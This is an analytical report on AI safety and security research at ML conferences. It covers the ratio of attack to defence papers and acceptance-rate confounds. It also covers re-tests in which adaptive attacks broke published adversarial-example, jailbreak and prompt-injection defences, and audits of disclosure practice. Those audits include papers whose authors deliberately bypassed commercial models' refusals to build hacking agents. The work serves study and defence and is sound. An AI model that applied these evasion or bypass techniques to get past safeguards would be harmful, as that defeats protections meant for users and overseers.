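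Most of the growth came from papers with no connection to a listed organisation or funder, which rose from four in 2019 to 804 in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text (16%) in 2026. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. Unlisted university groups also count as outsiders, even if they work only on safety.

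Conference acceptances probably matter more to doctoral students, who usually need them, than to researchers at safety organisations, whose employers may care little where a paper appears. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former quantitative trader who built a database of such papers, says that most of them come from academics trying to build a reputation rather than reduce the danger from AI. This is the author's impression, not a measurement. Academics may also have moved into safety because chatbots gave them something new and accessible to study.

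### Security workshops in 2026

Three of the 102 workshops in NeurIPS's 2026 list have "security" or "secure" in their titles. One, in Paris, covers the theory, practice and fundamental limits of language-model security. Another, in Sydney, covers the safety and security of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as booking a trip. The third, in Atlanta, is about quantum machine learning. Two more focus on privacy, and one is about child safety.

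The agents workshop is the third in its series within a year. The first was at ICLR 2026, according to ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*. The organisers thought the subject had become more urgent since then because agents were starting to interact with one another in online communities.

The count of three security workshops out of 102 does not measure how many people at NeurIPS care about security. The selectors deliberately balanced research areas and also had to consider how many rooms each site had. They could have accepted three security workshops from ten proposals, turning down seven to make room for other subjects, or received only three proposals and accepted them all.

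### Submission and selection

Counts of accepted papers have the same limitation. Suppose researchers submit 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers of similar quality, and NeurIPS accepts 25% of each. The programme will have 50 attacks and 25 defences, a ratio of two to one, although the reviewers had no preference. The ratio among accepted papers is the ratio among submissions multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rates:

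accepted attacks / accepted defences = (submitted attacks / submitted defences) × (attack acceptance rate / defence acceptance rate)

A count gives only the left-hand side. Very different conferences could produce the same 50 attacks and 25 defences:

| Attacks submitted | Defences submitted | Attacks accepted | Defences accepted | Higher acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100 | 50 (25%) | 25 (25%) | Neither |
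| 150 | 150 | 50 (33%) | 25 (17%) | Attacks |
| 250 | 50 | 50 (20%) | 25 (50%) | Defences |

The total number of accepted safety papers may have grown because reviewers became more interested in the subject or because researchers submitted more papers about it. Surveys that find more published attacks than defences are ambiguous in the same way.

Even acceptance rates would not show whether reviewers prefer attack or defence papers. If attack papers were better on average, perhaps because it is easier to show that an attack works than that a defence will hold, reviewers with no preference would accept a higher share of them. Equal rates would then suggest a preference for defences. Researchers also choose topics partly by what conferences accepted in the past, so a preference from five years ago could still affect submissions today.

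### Acceptance rates by topic at ICLR

Measuring acceptance rates requires data on rejected papers, most of which NeurIPS keeps private. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted NeurIPS 2024 papers but only 268 rejected ones. They judged that no reliable conclusions could be drawn from this sample and studied ICLR instead.

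A study of 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 sorted them into topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. Among the 146 topics with enough papers, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. The average was 30.4%. Acceptance rates also differed between topics when papers had the same score. For papers scoring about 5 out of 10 in 2026, the typical gap between two topics was about six percentage points.

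Xu and colleagues' results indicate how much a difference in acceptance rates between topics could matter, although they did not set out to compare attacks with defences. In the example of 200 attack and 100 defence submissions, acceptance rates of 28% and 22% would produce about 2.5 accepted attack papers for every defence paper. If attacks had the highest rate they found, 46.0%, and defences the lowest, 18.3%, the ratio would be about five to one. If those two rates were swapped, more defence papers than attack papers would be accepted, despite half as many submissions.

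Ten emerging topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025, compared with 27.5% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking. If attacks on language models benefited from being new, defences for language models may have too. But ICLR accepted 29.9% of papers on language-model agents that year, also a new topic, which was slightly below its average of 32.2%.

Adversarial examples were among the five most successful subjects by acceptance rate at ICLR 2018, according to an analysis by the blogger prlz77. The conference accepted 36% of submissions overall. The keyword covers both attacks and defences, so we can't tell from the ranking whether reviewers preferred attacks or defences.

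The evidence on safety is also mixed. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of machine-written peer reviews, counted 535 papers at ICLR 2024 in an area that combined societal considerations, fairness, safety and privacy. That is about 7.4% of the 7,237 submissions Xu and colleagues report for the year. They found that this area was among the least successful. In 2026, a similar area received 1,512 submissions, about 7.7% of the total. Over the same two years, the tracker's share of accepted papers on safety nearly doubled.

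The areas are too broad to show whether reviewers began to favour safety while researchers' interest stayed the same. Safety papers could have replaced fairness papers within the area, or authors could have filed jailbreak papers under language models instead.

A proper test would classify every ICLR submission as an attack, a defence or both, and then compare the acceptance rates. It would have to treat withdrawals consistently. ICLR (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% (5,355 of 19,525 submissions), but that total includes 5,042 papers that were withdrawn and 779 that the organisers rejected for breaking the rules. Without those papers, the acceptance rate was 39%. If researchers withdrew defence papers more often than attack papers after bad reviews, leaving out withdrawals would make defences look more successful than they were.

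The test would also need several years of papers. With 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers, the margin of error on the difference between their acceptance rates would be about ten percentage points, too wide to detect a six-point gap.

Comparing only attack and defence papers with similar scores could reveal whether area chairs favour attacks. It would miss much of any preference among reviewers, because reviewers who like attacks would already have given them higher scores. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) identifies 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the point where acceptance was as likely as rejection, which would be a good sample for this comparison.

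### Work that never reaches these conferences

Neither count includes workshop papers, company reports, blog posts or unsubmitted preprints, so both understate the amount of research, especially in some subfields. The tracker has nine papers on control from eight years of conferences. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a 2025 Arb Research review that includes blog posts as well as papers, lists 22 works on the subject.

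The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has close to 4,000 papers, compared with the tracker's 2,328. Its author began with about 350 papers, collected around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had a language model decide which were about safety. Some of the additional papers reflect a different definition or appeared at other conferences, so the difference does not measure how many papers were never submitted. The database also misses many blog posts, because few papers cite them.

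Some attack researchers send their work to security conferences, which neither the tracker nor Silva covers. In *SoK*'s list of backdoor research, four security conferences account for three of the 24 papers from 2022 and 12 of the 37 from 2025, although the 2025 list does not include NeurIPS. If researchers are moving attack papers to security conferences, the number of attacks at NeurIPS could fall even if the total number published does not.

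## Defences that failed after publication, and the claim that reviewers favour attacks

A count of accepted papers gives the same weight to a defence that works and one that fails. Several teams have attacked published defences again, and most of the defences failed. Acceptance at a leading conference has therefore been a poor guide to whether a defence works.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences against adversarial examples from papers that ICLR had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to protect a model even against an attacker with full access to it. The study left out two defences that came with mathematical guarantees and one claimed to stop only attackers without such access. Each test kept to the limits that the defence's original paper had set, such as how far an attacker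 could change each pixel. The attacks defeated six defences completely and one partly.

Researchers usually search for adversarial examples by following the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. All seven defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness, so the usual search found few adversarial examples even though plenty still existed. Their designers took the search's failure as a sign of safety. One team had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, the defended model's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

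The two defences that held up relied on adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The researchers behind one had claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, because they had already tested it with a strong attack. Another team had reported 80% accuracy against changes twice as large, but this fell to 30% in the re-test. ICLR accepted both papers, but if high numbers impress reviewers, researchers who test their own work properly put themselves at a disadvantage.

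### Thirteen defences from three conferences

Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2017 almost no researchers had tested their defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat that particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

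The table shows the defences from both studies that allow a simple comparison. Each figure is the share of inputs the model classified correctly under attack. The studies allowed different amounts of change to the pictures, so the rows cannot be compared with one another.

| Re-test | Defence | Accuracy the authors reported | Accuracy after the re-test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Recoding pixel colours, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
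| 2018 | Transforming the picture, for example by compressing it | Over 60% | 0% |
| 2018 | Cleaning the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Resizing and padding the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training with examples from an earlier model | 16% | 15% |
| 2020 | Combining models that each learn a different code | 57% | Under 5% |
| 2020 | Blending the picture with other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% |
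| 2020 | Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Combining models trained to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% |

Some of the smaller drops are just as damaging as the large ones. The model that blended pictures was 42.5% accurate without the blending, so the defence added almost nothing. Recoding pixel colours lowered accuracy below the 47% that adversarial training achieved by itself.

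Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the thirteen defences at random. They wanted each to illustrate a distinct idea, and if they expected two to fail in the same way, they tested only one. They chose one defence because it improved on an earlier design and looked like a strong candidate, and another because its authors had tested it thoroughly, so they had not simply picked easy targets. They also reported every defence they had selected, so they did not hide any that survived. Because the sample was not random, the result does not show what share of all published defences would fail.

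Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind all thirteen papers before submitting their own. Twelve groups replied, and all acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr's team thought some version of the underlying ideas might still help, but complained that the researchers had not tested them well enough to know.

### Testing a defence by trying to break it

Authors who propose a defence claim that it withstands every attack within the limits they set, including attacks nobody has invented yet. One successful attack refutes that claim. A defence that survives ten known attacks may have survived only because nobody designed those attacks to defeat it.

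One of the thirteen defences was a detector whose paper reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. It worked because common attacks leave traces, such as making the model unusually confident in its wrong answer, but attackers can avoid leaving them. Once Tramèr and colleagues had worked out what the detector measured, they produced adversarial examples with normal measurements, and it caught none of them. Someone who did not know how the detector worked could have run the common attacks repeatedly and concluded that it was fairly good.

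Sometimes the original researchers had stopped their attacks too early. The team that trained its models to differ from one another ran its main attacks for ten steps. The same kind of attack with 250 larger steps cut the models' accuracy from 48% to 10%.

Reviewers are badly placed to test defences this thoroughly. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, formed a theory about where the defence might fail, and built and revised an attack to test it. A NeurIPS reviewer has about four weeks for several papers and may not receive any code. When code is supplied, NeurIPS warns that nobody has checked it for security problems and recommends running it in an isolated environment. Reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material. They can rate a paper a borderline acceptance despite "limited evaluation", which for a defence may mean that nobody has seriously tried to break it.

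A reviewer can ask the authors to try a stronger attack. The authors know the defence better than anyone, but they have the most to lose if the attack succeeds and only a few days to run it before their first reply is due.

Reviewers could have spotted some of the problems without running any code. One team reported an accuracy of nearly 40% even when an attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. Changes that large can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so a model choosing among ten categories should be right only about 10% of the time. The attack was therefore failing to find changes that must exist, but the team presented the result as evidence of robustness. Another team claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after an attacker had altered 55 pixels, although altering 25 can be enough to make a person read a different digit.

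A checklist of such warning signs would catch careless tests but not the detector, because none of its reported results were obviously suspicious. For defences like that, acceptance is mainly evidence that a few specialists found the idea interesting and saw no obvious mistake.

### Why language models are harder to test

Research on image classifiers had clear rules. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models lacks such clear rules, and that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress.

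They point out that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually use a second language model as a judge, but such judges have counted any answer that was not a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it was harmless. An attacker may also fool the judge. And if a defence uses the same judge to filter answers, it will get a perfect score by definition, because it blocks every answer the judge would count as harmful.

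A jailbreak can also be almost any text, including a long conversation or a fictional story, so researchers can't set a limit comparable to a maximum change per pixel in an image. Searching these possibilities automatically is difficult, and Rando and colleagues note that people have often found better jailbreaks than programs have. A defence also has to leave the model useful, because a chatbot that refuses every request would be safe by most measures. Because companies change commercial models without notice, a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

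The problems extend beyond jailbreaks. Researchers used to train a model on some records, hold others back, and test whether an attacker could tell which ones the model had been trained on. With a large language model, they often don't know what the training data contained. A model may be able to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* because it was trained on reviews and fan discussions, even if it wasn't trained on the novels. Checking this by training a second model without the books could cost millions of dollars.

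Some researchers see the loss of clear rules as a sign of progress, because the field has moved from artificial puzzles to attacks that matter. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true of ordinary attacks, but say that models have barely improved at resisting the strongest ones. They recommend that authors state whether they aim to expose a practical danger or advance scientific understanding. A practical danger can be worth reporting even if nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific work, they prefer smaller problems with exact definitions.

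### Re-tests of language-model defences

Later in 2025, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran the kind of re-test that image defences had failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team got past all twelve, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence had let through 2% of attacks in a standard test and let through 96% in the re-test.

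Most developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they had not adapted. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice of image-classifier researchers a decade earlier. Their attack on a defence that relied partly on keeping its checking procedure secret succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the procedure and 95% of the time with it.

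These results are weaker evidence about peer review than the re-tests of 2018 and 2020, because the team did not require the defences it chose to have been accepted at a conference. One was a commercial Google product. The team also gave its attackers a lot of computing power, since it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A filter that fails such a test can still stop casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having for that reason.

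Researchers at language-processing conferences such as NAACL have found the same pattern. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against prompt injection for a 2025 NAACL paper and bypassed each one more than half the time.

Automated testing has improved since Rando and colleagues wrote their paper. Programs that learn from each failed attempt now break many defences, although Tramèr and colleagues said in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. People still do better than these programs. On a selection of defences and tasks, the automated search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. Automatic judges of success were also unreliable, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

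Better automation could eventually let a reviewer re-test a defence in an afternoon. But NeurIPS currently bars reviewers from giving submitted code to any language model it has not approved, so they could use an AI agent for this only if NeurIPS supplied it.

### Attacks and defences in the survey literature

Researchers might reasonably prefer to write about attacks if defences so often fail. Zhang argues that the field encourages this by giving more credit for finding weaknesses than for repairing them. The evidence comes from the reference lists of review articles.

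Zhang labelled the papers cited in 16 reviews that organise research on a security topic and removed duplicates, which left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defence. In further surveys, Zhang counted a mean of 41.8 relevant attack papers across 21 surveys and 29.3 relevant defence papers across 19. The average ratio was 2.15 attacks to one defence.

That last figure exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defences and another cites half as many, the two balance out, but their ratios average 1.25. Of the 24 surveys listed in Zhang's appendix, 16 have both counts. Together they cite 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, a ratio of 1.45. The average of 2.15 also leaves out one of the 16, which cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers.

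The ratio also depends heavily on which reviews are counted. Before duplicates are removed, the first 16 reviews cite 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out one review about attacks (172 attack papers and five defence papers) lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out one review about defences with mathematical guarantees instead (19 attack papers and 162 defence papers) raises it to 1.92.

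Zhang also grouped the papers cited in the 16 reviews by where they had appeared:

| Conference | Subject | Attack papers cited per defence paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
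| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

The cited papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR thus include slightly more defences than attacks. This weakens the claim that NeurIPS reviewers are to blame for an excess of attacks, although the review with 162 defence papers may account for much of the difference.

None of these ratios measures what reviewers prefer. They count citations in surveys, not acceptance decisions, and, like counts of accepted papers, they cannot show whether a difference comes from what researchers submit or what reviewers accept. Zhang acknowledges that the counts reflect how review authors represent the field and do not directly measure its output.

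### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang's explanation of the imbalance is more persuasive than the counts. Researchers can present an attack as new if they find a new weakness or apply a known technique to a new target, and every new commercial model is another target. Researchers proposing a defence have to show that it still works when an attacker adapts to it, which takes much longer and may fail.

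Reviewers may also hold attacks and defences to different standards. To show that an attack works, researchers need to break only one version of one model, sometimes under favourable conditions. For example, some attacks that recover private training data work best when the model learns from one record at a time. People expect a defence to work on many models without making them slow or inaccurate. A defence that makes a model more robust can also weaken the model's protection of private data.

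Other causes lie outside the review process. People tend to remember the discovery of a weakness as an insight and see a defence as a temporary repair. Attacks can also be much cheaper to demonstrate than defences. Researchers have extracted neural networks from devices by taking physical measurements with ordinary laboratory equipment, but protecting the devices may require new hardware. Companies have reason to keep their defences secret, so published research may make defenders look less active than they are.

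The claim about stricter standards is hard to reconcile with the re-tests. If reviewers at the three conferences had required defences to survive strong adaptive attacks, they would have rejected most of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Defences seem to face the strict standard after publication, when other researchers try to break them. That could still discourage people from working on defences, because a successful attack can invalidate the main result of a paper they spent a year on.

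Zhang discusses two objections. The first is that researchers must understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. Zhang accepts this for new subjects but not for older ones, such as adversarial examples, where researchers have catalogued attacks for years. In the 16 reviews, the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, when any early need for extra attacks should have been fading. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the delay before new papers appear in reviews.

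The other objection is that the field already has enough ideas for defences but lacks engineers to put them into use. Zhang partly agrees, and calls for more support for deployment and maintenance as well as for published research. Zhang proposes more realistic tests, clearer routes from papers to working products, and more institutional support, but does not specify which changes to conferences, funding or hiring would bring these about.

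### The case against another jailbreak paper

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a poster at ICLR 2025 with its full text on ICLR Blogposts, Rando makes the related complaint that many papers on attacks teach readers little. The paper compares jailbreak research to the contests over ImageNet, a collection of pictures on which researchers competed for slightly better classification scores. Many jailbreak researchers take a known weakness, such as a model's susceptibility to fictional role-play, and find a variation that succeeds 5% more often, but readers already knew that role-play worked. Researchers testing defences still commonly use one of the original automated jailbreak methods and ignore its slightly improved successors.

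Rando thinks a main conference should accept a jailbreak paper if it exposes a weakness in a system that its developers claimed was robust, or explores a new kind of system, such as an AI agent. Getting around a company's latest patch with a small change would not qualify, because people already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

Rando records three replies from colleagues:

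- **Researchers are poor judges of their own work.** Most people think their own paper is the exception, so reviewers should help decide which ones matter. Rando agrees, and suggests asking colleagues for their opinion before starting a project.
- **Small advances still have value.** They bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but would rather see those people work on more promising problems.
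- **Models are becoming safer in practice.** Rando attributes most of this to closed systems with many layers of protection, which outsiders find hard to study, and says that every system has still been broken in some way.

Rando's description of the literature is an expert's impression and doesn't count how many accepted jailbreak papers merely vary an old method. But it fits Zhang's account of novelty, because a small variation on a known attack is quick to produce and easy to measure.

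The best argument for publishing attacks is that they exposed the weak defences. Without the re-tests, a hospital or a bank might have relied on a defence that was reported to stop almost every attack but stopped almost none. Nasr and colleagues defend releasing their own methods by arguing that staying silent would be more dangerous, because people would keep building defences that only appear to work. Attack research can also reduce unnecessary fears. One review in Zhang's sample found that some attacks on private training data were less threatening than earlier papers had suggested.

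This argument supports papers that attack defences people trust, because they can change what people use. A fifth fictional scenario that fools the same chatbot probably won't. Counting papers obscures this difference. The study by Tramèr and colleagues would count as one attack paper under Zhang's definition, and the thirteen papers it refuted would count as thirteen defence papers, although readers can learn more about defences from the study than from most defence papers.

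It also makes favouring defence papers risky. If NeurIPS accepted more of them without demanding better tests, it would probably publish more defences that fail. Rewarding authors for testing their own defences severely, even when this lowers the numbers they can report, would address Zhang's concern without that risk.

### Negative results as a contribution type

The "negative results" type, new in 2026, might suit papers on failed defences, though NeurIPS (2026) illustrated it with two well-known papers from outside security. One proved that several notions of fairness in risk scores cannot all hold at once, and the other showed that common explanations of why neural networks work on new data were inadequate.

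In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks for a surprising result that changes how researchers approach an important question. Authors must analyse why the result occurred, not merely report a disappointing experiment. They do not have to offer a remedy, which helps researchers who have broken a defence but cannot repair it.

The 2018 re-test would probably have qualified, because Athalye and colleagues found one cause behind seven failures and showed that a standard test could mislead researchers. But they did not need a special category, because ICML published their paper that year. A re-test of a single defence would have more trouble qualifying today, because after so many failures, few specialists would be surprised by another.

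The new type could do more for people who break their own defence before anyone else does. Suppose a student spends a year on a filter for prompt injection, attacks it seriously and finds that it fails. Under the ordinary criteria, the student has a strong incentive to report only the weaker tests. The paper could now count as a negative result if it explains why a whole family of filters must fail in the same way, and it might save other teams a year each. A paper showing only that this one filter failed would have little chance of acceptance under the guidelines.

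Many re-tests would fit better in the evaluations and datasets track, where exposing a failure in existing methods counts as original work. One paper found that medical AI systems were less ready for use than their test scores suggested, and NeurIPS assigns it to that track because it was mainly about evaluation. Authors have to choose a track before they submit, since they cannot change the contribution type afterwards or send the same paper to both tracks.

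## Whether authors of attack papers warn the owners of the systems

Before submitting their paper on breaking thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind each one. A warning matters more when the target is a product with users, because its owner may be able to repair it before attackers read about the flaw. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should follow the owner's disclosure procedure, but nobody appears to have published an audit of how many NeurIPS papers report doing so. Available audits cover language-processing papers, research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, and the main security conferences.

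In each case the auditors read the papers but did not ask the authors whether they had warned anyone, so they could not distinguish a team that emailed a company but left this out of its paper from a team that told nobody.

### Language-processing papers

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. To find them, they searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing research, for "security" together with terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion". They estimate that the sample includes at least 35% of the security papers at the main language-processing conferences. The sample includes papers on defences as well as attacks.

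The researchers checked each paper's introduction, conclusion, limitations, ethics section and footnotes for any mention that its authors had warned anyone. If they found nothing, they searched the whole text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the 80 papers reported a coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. Authors mentioned misuse more often than any other harm, but in only 37% of the papers.

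Many of the tested models had no owner who could have acted on a warning, which makes the zero less damning. Some were small networks the researchers had trained themselves. Others were older models that anyone can download, such as Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa. Lent and colleagues think Google and Meta were still candidates for a warning, because these models are still widely used. Either company could at least have told users about the risk. Papers that only proposed a defence may have had nothing to disclose.

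The papers on newer commercial models are stronger evidence of a problem. Their authors could have written to a company such as OpenAI, which could have changed its system, but these papers did not report whether anyone had contacted the company. Most of the sample concerned models that anyone could download, so an audit restricted to commercial targets would have covered less than half of the papers.

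Lent and colleagues also found that 36% of the papers had no usable code, because the authors had not released any, the link was broken, or the repository was empty. Authors in this field often justify publishing an attack by saying that it raises awareness. But defenders have many other duties and little time to rebuild an attack from its description, while criminals will make the time, so missing code arguably hurts defenders more. This is a good reason to release code once the owner has had a chance to respond, but a poor one when nobody has warned the owner, since attackers can be very quick. Lent and colleagues cite a security company's finding that attackers had exploited more than half of a group of widely abused software flaws within a day of disclosure.

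They recommend that authors warn the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say in the paper that they did. For a downloadable model, authors could email its makers or post a notice on the website that hosts it. A public notice would also reach attackers, so this advice works best for general risks that users can guard against.

### Agents that carry out cyberattacks

*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors built a language-model agent to break into computer systems. Of these, 35 came from an index of peer-reviewed work, and the other 19 were preprints that cited one of two early papers in the field. Happe coded all 54, two language models coded them separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed the disagreements.

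Commercial models often refuse to help with break-ins, so researchers who build these agents may have to get past the refusals. In nine papers (17%), they did so deliberately and did not report warning the model's provider. In three more, they chose a model because its safeguards were weaker. No team reported telling a provider how its safeguards had failed. Three teams did tell providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, but none of the three had reported bypassing safeguards.

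One paper described a new flaw in ordinary software, and its authors reported it to the vendor. A single case is weak evidence, but it fits Happe and Cito's explanation that researchers in this field treat getting past a refusal as a routine step in an experiment. The practice goes back to the two early papers, and researchers may assume that providers already know about it.

This is also one of the few audits that cover both peer-reviewed papers and preprints. Researchers bypassed safeguards or picked a weakly protected model in 23% of the peer-reviewed papers and 21% of the preprints. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the audit found no sign that peer review discouraged the practice. The few papers that reported a software disclosure or restricted access to their code for security reasons were all preprints.

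Happe and Cito stress that a missing statement is a gap in reporting, not proof of misconduct. Authors may also have had a reason for telling nobody, and *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how the safeguards of commercial models weaken during long conversations, gives one. Its author did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, on the grounds that the successful ways of framing a harmful request were already well known, but withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. Wording that is useful to an attacker is probably also useful to the company that has to block it.

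### Papers at security conferences

Reports of disclosure are much more common at the four leading security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. In *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) assessed all 1,154 papers that these conferences published in 2024 and found that 257 (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities.

Three researchers coded the papers for mentions of responsible or vulnerability disclosure. They compared notes after every batch of 30 until they had finished 460, and then one person coded each remaining paper. The lead author checked a random tenth of the total. The mentions do not show how long a vendor had to respond or whether it fixed anything.

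The 22% is a share of all papers, including many that had nothing to disclose. Among papers that found a flaw in someone else's product, the share must be higher. For example, if there were 400 such papers and all 257 mentions came from them, the share would be 64%.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 839 security papers (73%), compared with 51% of the language-processing papers. Most of the 839 contained proofs, system designs or methods for detecting flaws. The technical security papers that did discuss ethics concentrated on disclosure.

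| Audit | Papers | Type of research | Reported warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lent and colleagues | 80, from 2019 to 2024 | Attacks and defences at language-processing conferences | None |
| *Recognition Without Mitigation* | 54, from 2023 to 2026 | Agents that carry out cyberattacks | None for nine bypassed safeguards, one for one software flaw |
| Sri Ramulu and colleagues | 1,154, from 2024 | Everything at four security conferences | 257 papers mention disclosure |

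Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the security and language-processing conferences. If language-processing papers had mentioned disclosure as often as papers at the security conferences, the chance of finding no mention in a sample of 20 from 2024 would have been less than 1%.

### How research ethics committees work

Three of the four security conferences now have a research ethics committee. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues for the 2026 CCS conference, traces how these committees developed. It draws on 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers, several of whom had chaired a conference or an ethics committee.

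The ethics committees followed a scandal in 2021, when S&P accepted a paper whose authors had sent faulty code to the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, without their consent. The authors wanted to see whether such code could be accepted into Linux. They later withdrew the paper. S&P and USENIX Security set up committees in 2022, and NDSS has one too. CCS leaves ethical questions to its track chairs, who each oversee one area of research.

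When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two members of a committee read it, question the authors through the submission website, and recommend what to do. Only the program chairs can reject the paper, and in a few cases they have published a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics attached.

The procedure is thus much like ethics review at NeurIPS, but security researchers are used to disclosure. One interviewee called it the area where their field had the most experience and could therefore have the most rules. If a paper does not mention a warning, the committee can ask about it, and authors can often fix the problem while they answer their reviews, which is not possible when an experiment has already harmed people. One committee chair also supported rejecting papers for missing disclosure, provided the call for papers had stated the requirement.

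A late warning may satisfy the committee within days but leave the owner too little time to fix the flaw. Other interviewees wanted exceptions to the usual waiting period because some vendors had broken agreements about when to disclose flaws, and because hardware makers can need an unusually long time to change a product.

The committees also miss problems, since reviewers who concentrate on technical questions may not flag them. One interviewee proposed also checking a random sample of papers. Another interviewee had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and a second accept it. Some junior researchers wanted advice before starting a project. Two senior researchers said that a service for authors with ethical questions had closed because few people used it.

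Stricter rules have caused problems for authors. USENIX Security began to require an ethics section in every paper in 2025, and Hantke and colleagues report that it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Authors get an extra page for the section, so it takes no space from their results. Two junior interviewees admitted to copying such text from other papers or having a language model write it. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines from year to year, so authors have to rewrite the section whenever they resubmit a paper.

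For 2026, USENIX Security requires authors to analyse how their work affects different groups of people. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*, Paschal Amusuo, a co-author of a guide to such analyses, says that many researchers, himself included, had considered risks only while writing the paper. *Recognition Without Mitigation* compares the 2026 rules at six security conferences. The four leading ones expect or encourage coordinated disclosure where it applies. The other two, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, have no such provision, although all six can reject a paper for inadequate attention to ethics.

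Several of the 20 people Hantke and colleagues interviewed suggested a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, which would be quicker to complete than an essay. The NeurIPS checklist has no question about warning a system's owner, so they would have to add one. All 20 had agreed to talk about research ethics, so they may care about it more than most of their colleagues do.

### Rules and systems as explanations

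Some of the difference between fields probably comes from rules. In 2024, the calls for papers at S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security included expectations for disclosing vulnerabilities, while CCS gave authors only minimal guidance on ethics. Hantke and colleagues searched that year's papers for ethics-related terms and found them in 16.5% of papers at CCS, compared with 20.7% to 28.3% at the other three. That difference would fit with guidance affecting what authors wrote. But CCS may have published more papers on subjects that raise few ethical questions, and the search did not measure disclosure separately.

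The systems that people study probably explain more. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a browser knows which company makes it, and that company can send its users a fix. A language researcher who fools a downloaded copy of BERT has nobody comparable to write to, and a stricter conference rule would not change that. The agent papers support this explanation, since researchers in a single field reported a software flaw but did not report any of the nine safeguard bypasses.

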